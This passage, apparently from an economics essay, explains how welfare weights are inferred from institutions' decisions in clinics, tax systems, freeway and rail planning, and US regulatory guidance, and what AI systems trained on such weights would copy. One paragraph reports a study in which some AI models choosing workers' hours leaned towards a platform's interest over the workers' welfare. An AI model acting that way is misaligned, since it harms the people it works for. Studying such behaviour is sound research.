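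Outcomes can also reveal errors. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives conditions under which records of hiring, medical diagnosis or pretrial release can reveal systematic prediction mistakes, and a statistical test for them. For example, suppose the clinic's doctors do not care whether patients apply by post or by phone (an exclusion restriction), and that patients who write would gain more from treatment than otherwise similar patients who phone. If the clinic keeps treating the callers and refusing the writers, no welfare weights can explain its choices, so it is probably making a mistake. This conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction and on an estimate of what the refused patients would have gained.

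A new institution may make mistakes because it is still learning which options are best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers choosers whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how strongly. To learn more, we need a stronger assumption about their errors, such as that worse mistakes are rarer. From a young aid agency's decisions, we might learn that it prefers to help one village before another, but not how large a difference in need would reverse that preference.

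### Options the institution did not have

Suppose the clinic gives its single dose to A, who gains 2 years, when a third patient, C, who lives in the next district, would have gained 9. An economist who counts C among the options will infer that the clinic gives A at least 4.5 times as much weight as C. But if the law forbids the clinic to treat people from other districts, its decision is not evidence of how it values C. The law may reflect the legislature's values, but these are separate from the clinic's.

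Differences in how many doses patients need can mislead in the same way. Suppose the clinic has two doses, and B needs both to gain 5 years. A needs one dose to gain 2 years, and another patient, D, needs one to gain 4. Treating A and D adds 6 years, so a clinic that gives all patients equal weight would turn B away. An economist who compared only A with B would conclude that the clinic favours A.

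The inverse-optimum method assumes that a government can slightly change the tax at any income. But if a legislature will accept only three or four tax brackets, the government can change a rate only for everyone in a bracket together. Its choice of rate then reveals at most an average weight for the people affected. Any finer pattern within the bracket comes from the economist's assumption that the government could have treated those people differently.

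Options that an institution never considered are harder to handle. A transport department might overlook a rural bus route because nobody suggested it, or because its staff never ask rural people what they need. Treating the route as unavailable would excuse the staff's neglect, while treating it as rejected would imply a deliberate judgement that nobody made. It seems best to estimate the weights both ways and report how much the results differ.

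Records of the alternatives available at each decision would help to separate an institution's preferences from its constraints. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a study of AI agents that choose people's working hours, recommends audit records of this kind. An economist can also check whether decisions change when a constraint disappears. If the clinic still refuses patients like C after the law changes, the law alone does not explain its behaviour.

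Rawat and Rust explain why such changes are informative. An economist can always explain a record perfectly by assuming that the value of each action is the logarithm of how often the chooser takes it, but the resulting model may fail once the actions' consequences change. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine that person's values up to a constant. The proof does not cover a chooser with unknown biases, and a person's values may change along with the law.

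### Units of well-being

Suppose we knew the clinic's beliefs and options and had ruled out mistakes. Its weights would still depend on the unit of benefit. For any positive number $c$,

$$w_A u_A = \frac{w_A}{c}\,(c\,u_A)$$

so we can multiply A's utilities by $c$, divide A's weight by $c$, and predict exactly the same decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of rescaling unproblematic when there is one chooser with one set of preferences, because the ranking of options stays the same. When we compare people, though, the choice of $c$ can determine who seems to count for more.

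The clinic's ratio of between 2.5 and 3.5 was for healthy years. Perhaps its doctors think a healthy year does A three times as much good as it does B, because A is bringing up small children. Measured in good done, the ratio is then between 0.83 and 1.17, which is compatible with equal concern for both patients. We cannot tell from the decisions whether the doctors favour A or think A benefits more from each year.

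Tax data have the same limitation, because they do not show how much good a dollar does each person. The main French estimates assumed that an extra euro does everyone equal good. Bourguignon and Spadaro then tried utility curves on which extra money does rich people less good, keeping the same tax system and the same assumed strength of people's response (an elasticity of 0.5). The point above which the average weight was negative moved from about the 92nd percentile of single workers to beyond the 95th.

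Choosing a common unit, such as a healthy year or a point of life satisfaction, makes the comparison between people explicit, but it cannot prove that the unit is worth the same to everyone. If two people both rate their lives 7 out of 10, no record of an institution's decisions can show whether they are equally well off. Researchers can ask about health, income and daily experience to make the comparison more reasonable, but part of it will remain a judgement. They should at least publish weights in the unit they used to estimate them and show how other plausible conversions would change the result.

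### Decisions by majority

Many institutions decide by vote, and the results may not reflect any one person's weights, though sometimes they do. Suppose three doctors vote on whether to treat A or B, and they think A's healthy years should count 1, 3 and 10 times as much as B's, respectively. The doctor with the middle figure is always on the winning side, so the committee's decisions match a ratio of 3.

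Adding a third patient can make the committee inconsistent. Suppose that A, B and C would each gain one year, and that the doctors hold these weights:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second doctor | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third doctor | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The committee's three doctors prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No weights can fit these decisions, because A's weight would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. Each doctor's preferences are consistent, and the cycle comes only from combining their votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

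The outcome can also depend on the order of voting. If the committee first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it treats C. If it starts with B and C, it treats A. A record of only the final decisions would give a misleading impression of which patient the doctors preferred.

A model that allows for random errors can hide the problem. If an economist fits one to equal numbers of the three decisions, the best estimate is that the committee gives A, B and C equal weight and chooses carelessly, even though no doctor weighs the patients equally or chooses carelessly.

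The best remedy is to estimate each member's weights from their own votes, where those are available. This would also show how much the members disagree, although they may vote partly to get re-elected. Where only the group's decisions are public, an economist can search for cycles and report what share of the decisions no single set of weights can explain. Few cycles would be a good sign, but the implied weights might still not match those of any committee member.

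### Incomes chosen by AI agents

The weights that economists infer from taxes also depend on taxpayers' choices, because the envelope theorem assumes that workers have chosen their hours well. Zhang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails if an AI agent chooses the hours, because the agent may misunderstand what the worker wants or serve a platform's interests. They call the resulting income "welfare-opaque". They prove that a change in hours can affect workers' well-being differently in two economies with the same tax schedule, distribution of incomes and response to taxes.

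This would affect the implied weight of top earners in the earlier example. At an elasticity of 0.3, their weight was 0.60, because a tax cut worth $5,000 to each of them cost the government $3,000. They also kept $3,000 of the extra income they earned, but the calculation assumed that the extra effort cancelled out this gain.

Now suppose that an agent was booking too much work for them, and that they would have needed $4,000 to make the extra effort worthwhile. Their net gain from the tax cut would be only $4,000, and the implied weight would be 0.75. If the agent had been booking too little work and they had needed only $2,000, their net gain would be $6,000 and the implied weight would be 0.50. (The amounts needed to make the effort worthwhile are invented.) An economist who saw only their tax returns could not tell these cases apart.

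Zhang and colleagues also tested how five AI models chose weekly hours for imaginary workers, with each option scored for the worker's welfare. When the prompt told the models to act as a personal assistant and maximise the score, they picked the best option in all 450 runs. In other runs, the prompt added a platform's interest in getting more work done. The Claude model still picked the best option in 711 of 720 runs. The GPT-mini model chose longer hours than were best for the worker in 196 of 720 runs and shorter hours in 11. GLM erred towards shorter hours more often than longer ones.

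The models made these recommendations in invented situations, so the results do not show how much real incomes would change. Displaying the scores also made the task unusually easy. In a follow-up, the models ranked the best option first in all 89 valid answers when they saw the scores, but in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from a formula. So an agent with good intentions could still choose the wrong hours. The experiment supports the claim that different agents would distort incomes in different ways, so economists could not apply one standard correction.

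Zhang and colleagues propose combining audits of the agents with surveys of how many hours people want to work. This could narrow the distortion to a range, though perhaps not to an exact figure, and an economist could then report a range of implied weights. In the example, if the economist knew that the cost of the effort was between $2,000 and $4,000, the weight would be between 0.50 and 0.75.

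### Checking a published set of weights

Before relying on a published set of weights, a reader can ask:

- Did the institution expect the same gains and costs that the researchers used, or did someone measure them later?
- Is there evidence about the institution's mistakes from outside the decisions themselves, such as outcomes or internal documents?
- Which options did the researchers count as available, and did law, budget or habit rule any of them out?
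- Does each weight apply to a dollar, a healthy year or a unit of well-being, and who decided how to convert between them?
- Did one person decide, or did a group vote, and how many decisions does a single set of weights fail to explain?
- If the weights depend on how people respond to a policy, did those people make their own choices?
- Do the signs and rough sizes of the weights survive other plausible elasticities, exclusion restrictions and measures of benefit?

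## Separating concern for people from political motives

An institution with accurate beliefs and a free choice may still pursue goals other than people's well-being, such as votes, a larger budget or fewer complaints. If an economist's model leaves out such a goal, the estimated welfare weights will partly reflect it. Daniel McFadden encountered this problem early, when studying how California's highway division chose freeway routes.

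### Freeway routes in California

According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, the work began in 1965, when one of McFadden's graduate students at Berkeley wanted help with thesis data on the division's choices. Economists then lacked good tools for analyzing choices between separate options, rather than choices of how much to buy. McFadden solved the problem in 1968, then published the theory in 1975 and the evidence in 1976.

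*The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* looks for a rule that would reproduce the division's decisions, whether or not any official had it in mind. McFadden tested how the division weighed benefits and costs, how it implicitly valued indirect ones, and whether political factors influenced its routes.

*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys the models behind this kind of study. Each route gets a score from its measured features, plus a random amount for everything the economist cannot see, and the division picks the route with the highest total. In the simplest version, the probability of each choice has the same form as in the PROGRESA ranking.

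Suppose that a route's score is

$$S = -C - bH - kO$$

where $C$ is its cost in millions of dollars, $H$ is the number of homes it destroys, and $O$ is 1 if the city council objects and 0 if it doesn't. One route costs $10 million and destroys 50 homes, and the council objects to it. Another costs $12 million and destroys 80 homes, but the council accepts it. (All these figures are invented.) If the division picks the second route, a model without the last term can only call the decision a mistake. With the last term, and ignoring the random amount, the decision implies that $k$ is at least $2 + 30b$. The division would spend another $2 million and destroy another 30 homes to avoid a fight with the council.

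Leaving out $O$ could also distort the weights on people. If councils in rich suburbs object more often, the division will tend to spare rich suburbs, and an economist who ignores the objections will conclude that the division cares more about rich families. But adding $O$ doesn't fully fix this, because a council may object for a good reason that the count of homes misses, such as the loss of a school. Part of $k$ would then measure concern for people. A better political variable would be unrelated to the harm a road does, like the number of months until the next election.

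The simplest model also goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. McFadden illustrates this with a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Similarly, suppose officials choosing a freeway route are torn between the valley and the coast, and pick the valley half of the time. Engineers then add a second coastal route, two streets from the first. The officials still face the same dilemma, so they still pick the valley half of the time. But under the model, three equally good routes would each be chosen a third of the time, so the valley route must be given a higher score to fit its larger share. An economist might then wrongly infer that the officials cared less about people in the valley.

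Political influence may also come too early for a study of final choices to detect. Paluch (1985), in *Coping with Complexity*, examined 26 route decisions by the Michigan Department of Transportation, including one for Interstate 69 in detail, to see whether environmental effects influenced the routes. A 1970 federal law required agencies to publish these effects for major projects. He found that the department narrowed the options early in planning to a few similar routes that all met the specific legal requirements, then chose among them mostly on engineering grounds. The public usually took part only in the later stages, when little was left to decide. If a well-connected neighbourhood had persuaded planners to drop a route at the start, weights estimated from the final choice would not reflect that influence.

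### What each rejected station reveals

California's high-speed railway makes it easier to isolate the political motive, because the planners needed votes for the railway itself. In November 2008, 52.6 percent of California voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds to start building a line from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with further stations in places such as Sacramento and San Diego. Planners had spent years designing the line, expecting a public vote. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) estimated how much the pursuit of votes shaped the planners' choice of stations.

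They first estimated who would gain from the line, using a model of how it would change the time and cost of commuting, business trips and leisure trips across 7,866 census tracts, which are small areas used for counting the population. The model predicted the largest gains in big cities and near the stations, and smaller gains in the sparsely populated Central Valley.

Fajgelbaum and colleagues then compared these predicted gains with the votes in each tract. The two could be related for other reasons. For example, people near a planned station might also be keener on public transport. The researchers therefore controlled for party membership, votes in related referendums and distance to stations, among other things. They also used random placements of stations along routes that planners had considered years earlier, to isolate differences in gains that were unrelated to local opinion. Voters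 responded strongly to expected local gains, with one more percent of local voters won over for every extra 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points, depending on the cost forecast.

The last step was to compare the chosen design with alternatives that the planners had not chosen. Let $\Delta W$ be the percentage by which an alternative would have changed total income gains, and $\Delta V$ the number of percentage points by which it would have changed the statewide vote. If $\lambda$ is what a percentage point of votes was worth to the planners, and their design was the best one by their own standards, then every alternative must satisfy

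$$\Delta W + \lambda\,\Delta V \le 0$$

Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that moving a station closer to a big city would have raised total gains by 0.2 percent and lost half a point of votes. The planners left the station where it was, so $0.2 - 0.5\lambda \le 0$, and $\lambda$ is at least 0.4. They also decided against moving another station to a town full of undecided voters, which would have lowered total gains by 0.3 percent and won a quarter of a point, so $\lambda$ is at most 1.2. An alternative that is worse on both counts doesn't narrow this range, because anyone who likes income and votes would reject it. If an alternative were better on both counts, either the planners or the economists would have made a mistake.

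The result is a range, as with the clinic's decisions about A and B. Moving a station a few hundred yards reveals very little about the planners' priorities, so Fajgelbaum and colleagues considered large moves, for example to the next-largest urban area without a station. The planners could also value a gain differently in different kinds of neighbourhood, so each inequality ruled out combinations of weights, not just values of $\lambda$. Any single prediction might be wrong, so the method requires the inequalities to hold only on average.

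The planners were willing to give up at most 0.89 percent of aggregate income gains for one more percentage point of votes, based on the costs forecast in 2008, or at most 0.14 percent based on the much higher costs forecast in 2022. The lower limit was above zero because the planners had passed over designs that would have raised incomes but lost votes. This evidence that votes mattered to them is firmer than the estimate of how much they mattered, which changes about sixfold with the forecast. The 2008 forecast seems the better guide to the planners' motives if they believed it, but they may have privately expected the project to cost more.

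### An electoral weight

In the study's model, the share of people in a tract who vote for the railway is

$$v = \frac{e^{\theta(G + A)}}{1 + e^{\theta(G + A)}}$$

where $G$ is the gain they expect, $A$ stands for their other reasons to support or oppose the project, and $\theta$ is how strongly gains affect votes. A small increase in $G$ raises $v$ by $\theta v(1-v)$ times that increase. Extra gains therefore win the most votes where opinion is evenly split, and very few where almost everybody has already decided.

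A planner who cares about both incomes and votes will act as if a gain to a resident of tract $i$ had a weight of

$$w_i + \mu\theta\,v_i(1-v_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the planner's concern for the person, and $\mu$ is the value of a vote in the same units. Suppose $w_i$ is 1 for everyone and $\mu\theta$ is 4.

| Support for the railway | Concern for the person | Electoral part | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
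| 20% | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

This planner cares equally about everybody, but an economist who ignored votes would infer that the planner valued people in evenly split areas 1.68 times as much as people in the most supportive ones. If the evenly split areas were poorer, the planner might seem especially concerned about the poor.

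To separate the two parts, economists need places whose residents are alike in the ways that might affect the planner's concern but differ in how easily their votes shift. Fajgelbaum and colleagues let $w_i$ depend on a tract's demographics, and they attribute to vote-seeking any remaining tendency of the planner to favour tracts with persuadable voters. This is another exclusion restriction, and it could fail. A planner who wanted to develop a neglected region for its own sake would look like a vote-seeker if people there happened to be undecided.

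Fajgelbaum and colleagues then calculated the best network for a planner who ignored votes. It placed many stations closer to the big metropolitan areas, whose residents would have supported the railway whatever they gained from it. This network would have raised the projected gross benefits by 15 to 25 percent. The pursuit of votes accounted for nearly all of the difference. The planners also seemed to give somewhat more weight to areas with more college graduates, but this had little effect on the network.

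Gross benefits exclude the cost of construction. When that cost is included, the main version of the model predicts that the railway would leave Californians slightly worse off on average at the costs forecast in 2008, and much worse off at those forecast in 2022. So although a network designed without regard to votes would have been better, it would not necessarily have been worth building.

The planners may also have wanted votes for the sake of the people who would use the trains. The railway needed a majority, so a planner who thought it would do a lot of good had reason to accept a slightly worse design with a better chance of approval. If one design is worth 100 units and has a 50 percent chance of passing, and another is worth 90 and has a 60 percent chance, the second has the higher expected value, 54 units to 50. Officials could sincerely have reasoned this way, because their own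 estimates of the benefits were higher than the study's. The estimated value of votes measures how much the planners would sacrifice for support, but it doesn't reveal whether they wanted it for the public's good or their own.

### The middle class in Dutch party programmes

Political motives are harder to isolate in tax policy, where no referendum shows how each group would respond to a different tax schedule. Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen (2016), in *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class*, compared several parties instead. Before every Dutch national election since 1986, the major parties have voluntarily sent detailed plans to CPB, a government-funded economic institute, which publishes the likely effects. The plans also matter after the election, since 92 percent of the measures that one later coalition adopted had appeared in the programme of one of its two parties,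 although the amounts changed in negotiations.

Zoutman and colleagues applied the inverse-optimum method to the tax and benefit plans of four parties in the 2002 election: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They used the same elasticities CPB uses to evaluate the plans. This avoids some of the usual doubt about what politicians believed, because the parties knew CPB would judge their plans using those elasticities.

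As expected, left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than right-wing parties did. But every party, including the Socialists, gave much more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, whether or not the poor had jobs. This is because Dutch marginal tax rates, including the loss of benefits as earnings rise, increased with income up to the most common income. According to the standard theory, rates should fall over that range if the government cares less about people the more they earn, so rising rates are optimal only if the weights rise too.

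Dutch socialists probably did not think a euro did more good in a middle-class household than in a poor one. Zoutman and colleagues describe several political reasons a party might still favor the middle class. Middle-income voters may form a coalition against both the rich and the poor. A left-wing party may give up some redistribution to attract people who disagree with it on other issues, or its more opportunistic members may win arguments with its idealists. These explanations fit a pattern that all parties share because they involve pressures on all parties. The differences between left and right are better evidence of what the parties' members valued, though they too could reflect which voters each party was courting.

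The weights for all four parties were also very close to those of the existing tax system. Zoutman and colleagues call this a status quo bias and conclude that the heated Dutch debates about redistribution "are mostly hot air". They suggest that parties may avoid bold positions because they will need coalition partners after the election, or that vested interests may block reform.

The method may also exaggerate the agreement. It treats each programme as the tax system the party would design from scratch, but parties write their programmes as amendments to existing law. A party that opposed the whole system but proposed only the few changes it could hope to pass would get almost the same weights as a party that supported it.

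An economist could treat a programme like a choice of station and look only at what the party's proposed changes reveal. In the American example, an extra dollar for the poor cost the government 1.77 times as much as one for the rich. A party that proposed taking a little from the rich to give to the poor would therefore value a dollar for the poor at least 1.77 times as much as one for the rich, while a party that proposed the opposite would value it at most 1.77 times as much. This method gives only a bound, but it distinguishes a party that wants much more redistribution from one that is content with the current level.

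### Why the weight on the rich changed

In the 2016 version of the study, every party gave the rich a slightly negative weight, so a small cut in the top tax rate would have been a Pareto improvement. In the published article, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), the weights of the rich are close to zero.

The most likely reason is a change in the assumed response of top earners, because Zoutman and colleagues had acknowledged that the negative weight would disappear if the elasticity at the top were lower. A small change would be enough. With an illustrative top rate of 60 percent and tail parameter $a$ of 3, the earlier formula for top incomes gives a weight of −0.125 at an elasticity of 0.25 and +0.10 at 0.20. In both versions of the study, the parties set taxes on the rich to raise roughly as much money as they could, and this describes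 their choices more usefully than the sign of the weight does.

The name of the weights also changed, from "social welfare weights" in the 2016 abstract to "political weights" in the 2017 abstract. The second name is better, because the method cannot distinguish ideology from tactics.

### Is following the voters a legitimate aim?

A defender of these policies might say that politicians are supposed to respond to voters, so a weight that reflects electoral pressure is as legitimate as one that reflects an official's private sense of fairness. This is partly right, because officials often know less than residents do about who would benefit from a project. In California, people's votes followed the gains predicted for their own neighbourhoods, so the votes were evidence of people's interests. A planner who ignored public opinion might build an efficient railway that most people didn't want.

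However, seeking votes is different from giving everyone an equal say. In the table of electoral weights, people in the area with 95 percent support have the lowest total weight because they agree with the project. Their votes count as much as anyone's on election day, but the planner gains little by offering them more. Most of them would surely object if they learned that their station had gone elsewhere because their support was safe. An area with only 5 percent support would have the same low weight, because its votes would be just as hard to shift. People who cannot vote, such as children, have electoral weight only through the adults nearby.

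Whether officials should give way to pressure also depends on what people are asking for. Carret (2026) argues that economists should study the motives of the people who fought over highways in postwar American cities. He finds that many of the highways' promoters had objectionable ideas about how a city should be ordered, while their opponents often had praiseworthy concerns. He also distinguishes legitimate opposition from NIMBYism, which is opposition to any development near one's own home. A department that always avoided the angriest neighbourhood would treat a community trying to save its homes the same as a rich suburb trying to keep strangers out. Both would get the same coefficient in McFadden's kind of model.

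So the appeal to democracy justifies some responses to voters better than others. It supports changing a design after residents explain that it would harm them much more than it supports moving a station because one town's voters are easier to win over than another's. A single estimated weight on votes can reflect both kinds of response.

### What an AI system would copy

Suppose a developer uses the total weights from the railway's planners in an AI system that decides where to put new clinics. Nobody will vote on the clinics, so the electoral part of the weights no longer has any purpose. The system would still favour neighbourhoods that were evenly split about the railway in 2008 over those that were firmly for or against it. If the developer kept updating the weights with new polls, residents who made up their minds would lose priority, so they would have a reason to pretend to be undecided.

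Because the railway study estimates the value of votes separately, a developer could set that value to zero and keep only $w_i$. Fajgelbaum and colleagues did this when they calculated what the network would be if votes had no value. The developer would still have to decide what to do about the extra weight on areas with more graduates. The planners may have thought that graduates would make better use of the trains, or graduates may have been better at lobbying, but neither would be a reason to give them better access to a clinic.

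Each Dutch party has a single weight for each income level, which combines its beliefs about justice with its campaign tactics and the tax law it inherited, so there is no separate electoral part to remove. An AI system that used these as moral weights would recommend moving money from the working poor to the middle class. It would also tend to find the existing Dutch tax system about right, because the weights came from plans that hardly changed it.

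## Choosing whose decisions to learn from

An AI system that learned how to weigh people's interests from California's railway planners would treat people differently from one that learned from Dutch political parties. A developer therefore has to choose which institutions, years and areas of policy the system should learn from. Even within one country, these choices can change the weights it learns a great deal.

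### Four decades of Swedish taxes

In *Political Preferences for Redistribution in Sweden*, Bastani and Lundberg (2016) applied the inverse-optimum method to Sweden's taxes and benefits from 1971 to 2012. They used official income records for single people without children. In most years, workers' weights rose with income up to about the middle of the distribution and then fell, much as they did for the Dutch parties. The weights for people without work were 1.6 to 3.3 times the population average, far higher than those for low-paid workers.

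The highest earners always had a negative weight, but it ranged from −6 to −0.2. In 1982 the state took 91 percent of an extra krona at the top, including value-added tax and social contributions. Bastani and Lundberg assumed an elasticity of 0.2 and estimated the tail parameter $a$ at between 3 and 4. With $a$ at 3.5, the formula for top incomes gives

$$g = 1 - 3.5 \times 0.2 \times \frac{0.91}{0.09} \approx -6.1$$

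Reforms then cut the top rate, and from the early 1990s the weight stayed just above −1. A system trained on the 1982 tax schedule would treat an extra krona for a rich Swede as about six times as harmful as a system trained on the 1995 schedule would.

Swedish officials also changed their minds about how people respond to taxes. The committee that prepared the 1991 tax reform settled on a labour supply elasticity of 0.25 to 0.3, while the government that cut taxes in 2007 used 0.1 for hours of work. If we treat these figures as stand-ins for the elasticity of taxable income, a weight of −1 becomes −1.5 to −2 with the committee's figures and 0 with the later government's. The weight, which appears steady after 1991, would then have risen substantially.

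The weight on people without work can change even when tax policy does not. Weights in this model average 1 across the population, so if workers average less than 1, everyone else must average more. If workers average 0.8, for example, the others must average 1.6 when 75 percent of people work and 2.1 when 85 percent do. Bastani and Lundberg found that the rise in this weight after the mid-1990s came entirely from more people working, but a developer who saw only the weights might mistake it for growing sympathy with the unemployed.

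### Differences between countries

Bargain, Dolls and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Inequality Aversion across Countries When Labor Supply Responses Differ*, applied the same general method to 17 EU countries and the United States, using tax rules from between 1998 and 2005. They too studied single people without children. They divided workers in each country into five equal groups by income and put people without work in a sixth. Some of the implied weights follow, again with an average of 1 in each country.

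| Country | People without work | Lowest-paid fifth of workers | Highest-paid fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sweden | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| United States | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Greece | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The Austrian figure is fragile because only 4 percent of the 206 Austrians in the sample, about eight people, had no work. The Swedish figure is nearly twice the highest one that Bastani and Lundberg found for any year. One likely reason is that Bastani and Lundberg counted anyone who earned less than the basic benefit as not working, which in some years meant over a third of people, while Bargain and colleagues counted only 11 percent of Swedes as not working. Two careful studies of the same government can therefore give a developer quite different weights.

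Bargain and colleagues also summarised each country with a single number, $\gamma$, by assuming that a person's weight is proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is disposable income. Someone with half as much income as another person has twice the weight if $\gamma$ is 1, but only 1.19 times the weight if $\gamma$ is 0.25. The estimated $\gamma$ was below 1 in the United States and most of southern and eastern Europe, around 1 in most of continental Europe, Britain and Ireland, and far above 1 in Sweden, Denmark and Belgium. The differences between these three groups were statistically significant, but many differences within them were not.

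Much of the gap depends on how people respond to benefits. Paying people who don't work costs a government more if the payments lead others to leave their jobs, so a government that pays generously anyway appears to value people without work very highly. When Bargain and colleagues assumed that taxes and benefits never led anyone to start or stop working, the ranking stayed roughly the same but most of the differences between countries vanished, although Belgium, Sweden and Denmark still stood out. This assumption may better reflect what governments intended when they set up the benefits, because official reports in Europe began to warn widely about such "inactivity traps" only later, in the late 1990s.

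Tax records also miss help that governments give outside the tax system. Bastani and Lundberg point out that Sweden provides child care, health care and education to everybody, while the United States relies more on help with food, housing and medical care for people with low incomes. A developer who learned only from American taxes would miss much of what the country does for its poor.

### An American weight that lasted fifteen months

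Governments sometimes write their weights down, which avoids the trouble of inferring them. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, revised its instructions for comparing benefits and costs. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) allowed agencies to estimate a regulation's effects on different income groups and to weight those effects by income, but did not require it. The weight on a dollar for group $i$ was

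$$w_i = \left(\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $y_i$ is the group's median income and $y_{\text{med}}$ is the national median. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and OMB set it at 1.4. For people on half the median income, the weight is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1.4} = 2^{1.4} \approx 2.64$$

For people on twice the median income, the weight is 0.38. The formula gives more weight to a dollar that goes to poorer people because it assumes the dollar does them more good, not because their well-being counts for more than anyone else's.

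The weights become extreme for very low incomes. Someone on a tenth of the median income would have a weight of 25. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends keeping all weights between 0.2 and 5, so that effects on the very poor do not outweigh everything else, but admits that these limits are arbitrary.

OMB's formula also favours the poor much more strongly than the American tax schedule does. Under OMB's formula, a dollar counts 1.76 times as much for one person as for another who earns 50 percent more. Hendren found about the same ratio in the tax schedule, but between the poorest and the richest Americans. A developer who wanted to copy the American government would get a very different system from its tax law than from its regulatory guidance.

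The guidance was not uniform either. Agencies' standard practice was to value a reduction in the risk of death equally for rich and poor, at $10 million to $12 million for each death avoided. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that this fits the income weights only if the extra weight on poorer people's dollars exactly offsets the smaller amount they will pay for safety. Suppose someone on half the median income would pay half as much as a median earner to avoid the same risk. Each of that person's dollars gets a weight of 2.64, and half of 2.64 is 1.32, so applying the weights consistently would value the poorer person's safety about a third more highly than the median earner's.

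The revision was short-lived. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023). On 31 January 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) instructed OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies normally add up dollars without weighting them. In April, OMB's director withdrew the matching guidance for federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 text (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *On Draft Circular A4, Behavioral Biases, and Discount Rates* had warned that the approach would lead to repeated revisions "as the political winds blow".

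A regulation might give $1 to someone on half the median income and cost a median earner $1.50. It would have a net benefit of $1.14 with the 2023 weights and a net cost of 50 cents without them. An AI system that followed the current guidance would have reversed its advice within fifteen months, although the regulation's effects on each person would not have changed.

We don't know whether anyone's view of the poor changed in that time. The executive order is about cutting the cost of regulation and does not mention income weights. An official could also accept that a dollar does more good for a poor person than a rich one but think taxes are a better way to redistribute than safety rules. So even when a government publishes a weight and then withdraws it, we may not learn what it values.

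### Looking for the general welfare in the law

A developer who looks beneath these changes for something more stable, such as the principles of a constitution, may find those principles undefined. The US Constitution twice names the "general Welfare" as an aim of government. In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that neither the Constitution, nor Acts of Congress, nor the Supreme Court has defined the term. He considers whether we could infer its meaning from the Bill of Rights and from laws that Congress passed and the Court upheld. He thinks this might be straightforward if Americans agreed about what the country should try to achieve, but they don't. Economists therefore have to guess at a social welfare function instead of deriving it from the law.

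The law is still useful as evidence. A statute that bars hospitals from refusing emergency patients who can't pay rules out some weights, even if its supporters had different reasons for it. But a body of law that rival majorities built up over two centuries may not reflect a single set of weights, for the same reason that the clinic's three doctors did not have one as a group.

An earlier version of the paper, Manski's *What is the General Welfare?* (February 2025), adds that people may disagree about how to combine their preferences. One person may want to add up everyone's well-being, while another wants to protect the worst off. A vote between these methods would itself need a method, and people could disagree about that too.

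### Weighing the institutions

The same difficulty arises when a developer tries to combine institutions. Suppose she averages their weights:

$$w = a_1w^{(1)} + a_2w^{(2)} + \dots + a_nw^{(n)}$$

Here $w^{(k)}$ is the set of weights implied by institution $k$'s decisions, and $a_k$ is how much that institution counts. She now needs weights on institutions as well as on people. She could infer those from how a higher body, such as a supreme court, has settled disputes between institutions. But courts in different countries and decades also disagree, and combining them would require yet another set of weights.

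Counting all institutions equally is also a choice. The average weight on people without work in Austria, Greece and the United States is 3.4 if each country counts once, but about 1.7 if each resident counts once, because the United States is so much larger. If each recorded decision counts once, the countries that kept the most records have the most influence on the average.

This regress has to end with a judgement that does not come from the records, but some are easier to defend than others. A city council has a better claim to set the weights for its own buses than a foreign finance ministry does. It is less obvious who should set them when a company's chatbot serves people in a hundred countries.

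### Four ways to choose

**Averaging** works well when institutions make unrelated errors, because the errors tend to cancel. They do not cancel when institutions share a bias, such as courting middle-income voters in both Sweden and the Netherlands. The result can also depend on arithmetic that should not matter. Suppose that one agency counts A four times as much as B, and another counts B four times as much as A. The average of A's weight relative to B's is

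$$\frac{4 + \tfrac14}{2} = 2.125$$

which seems to favour A. But the average of B's weight relative to A's is also 2.125, which seems to favour B. Multiplying the ratios and taking the square root avoids this problem and gives 1.

Some principles make no sense when averaged. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others, so that a health service cannot equalise both treatment rates and health outcomes. Suppose the treatment cures 80 percent of patients in one group and 40 percent in another group of the same size, and there are enough doses for half of all patients. One agency treats 50 percent of each group. Another treats 33 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second, which cures 27 percent of each. Averaging the two policies means treating 42 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second, which cures 33 and 23 percent,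 so neither treatment rates nor cure rates are equal.

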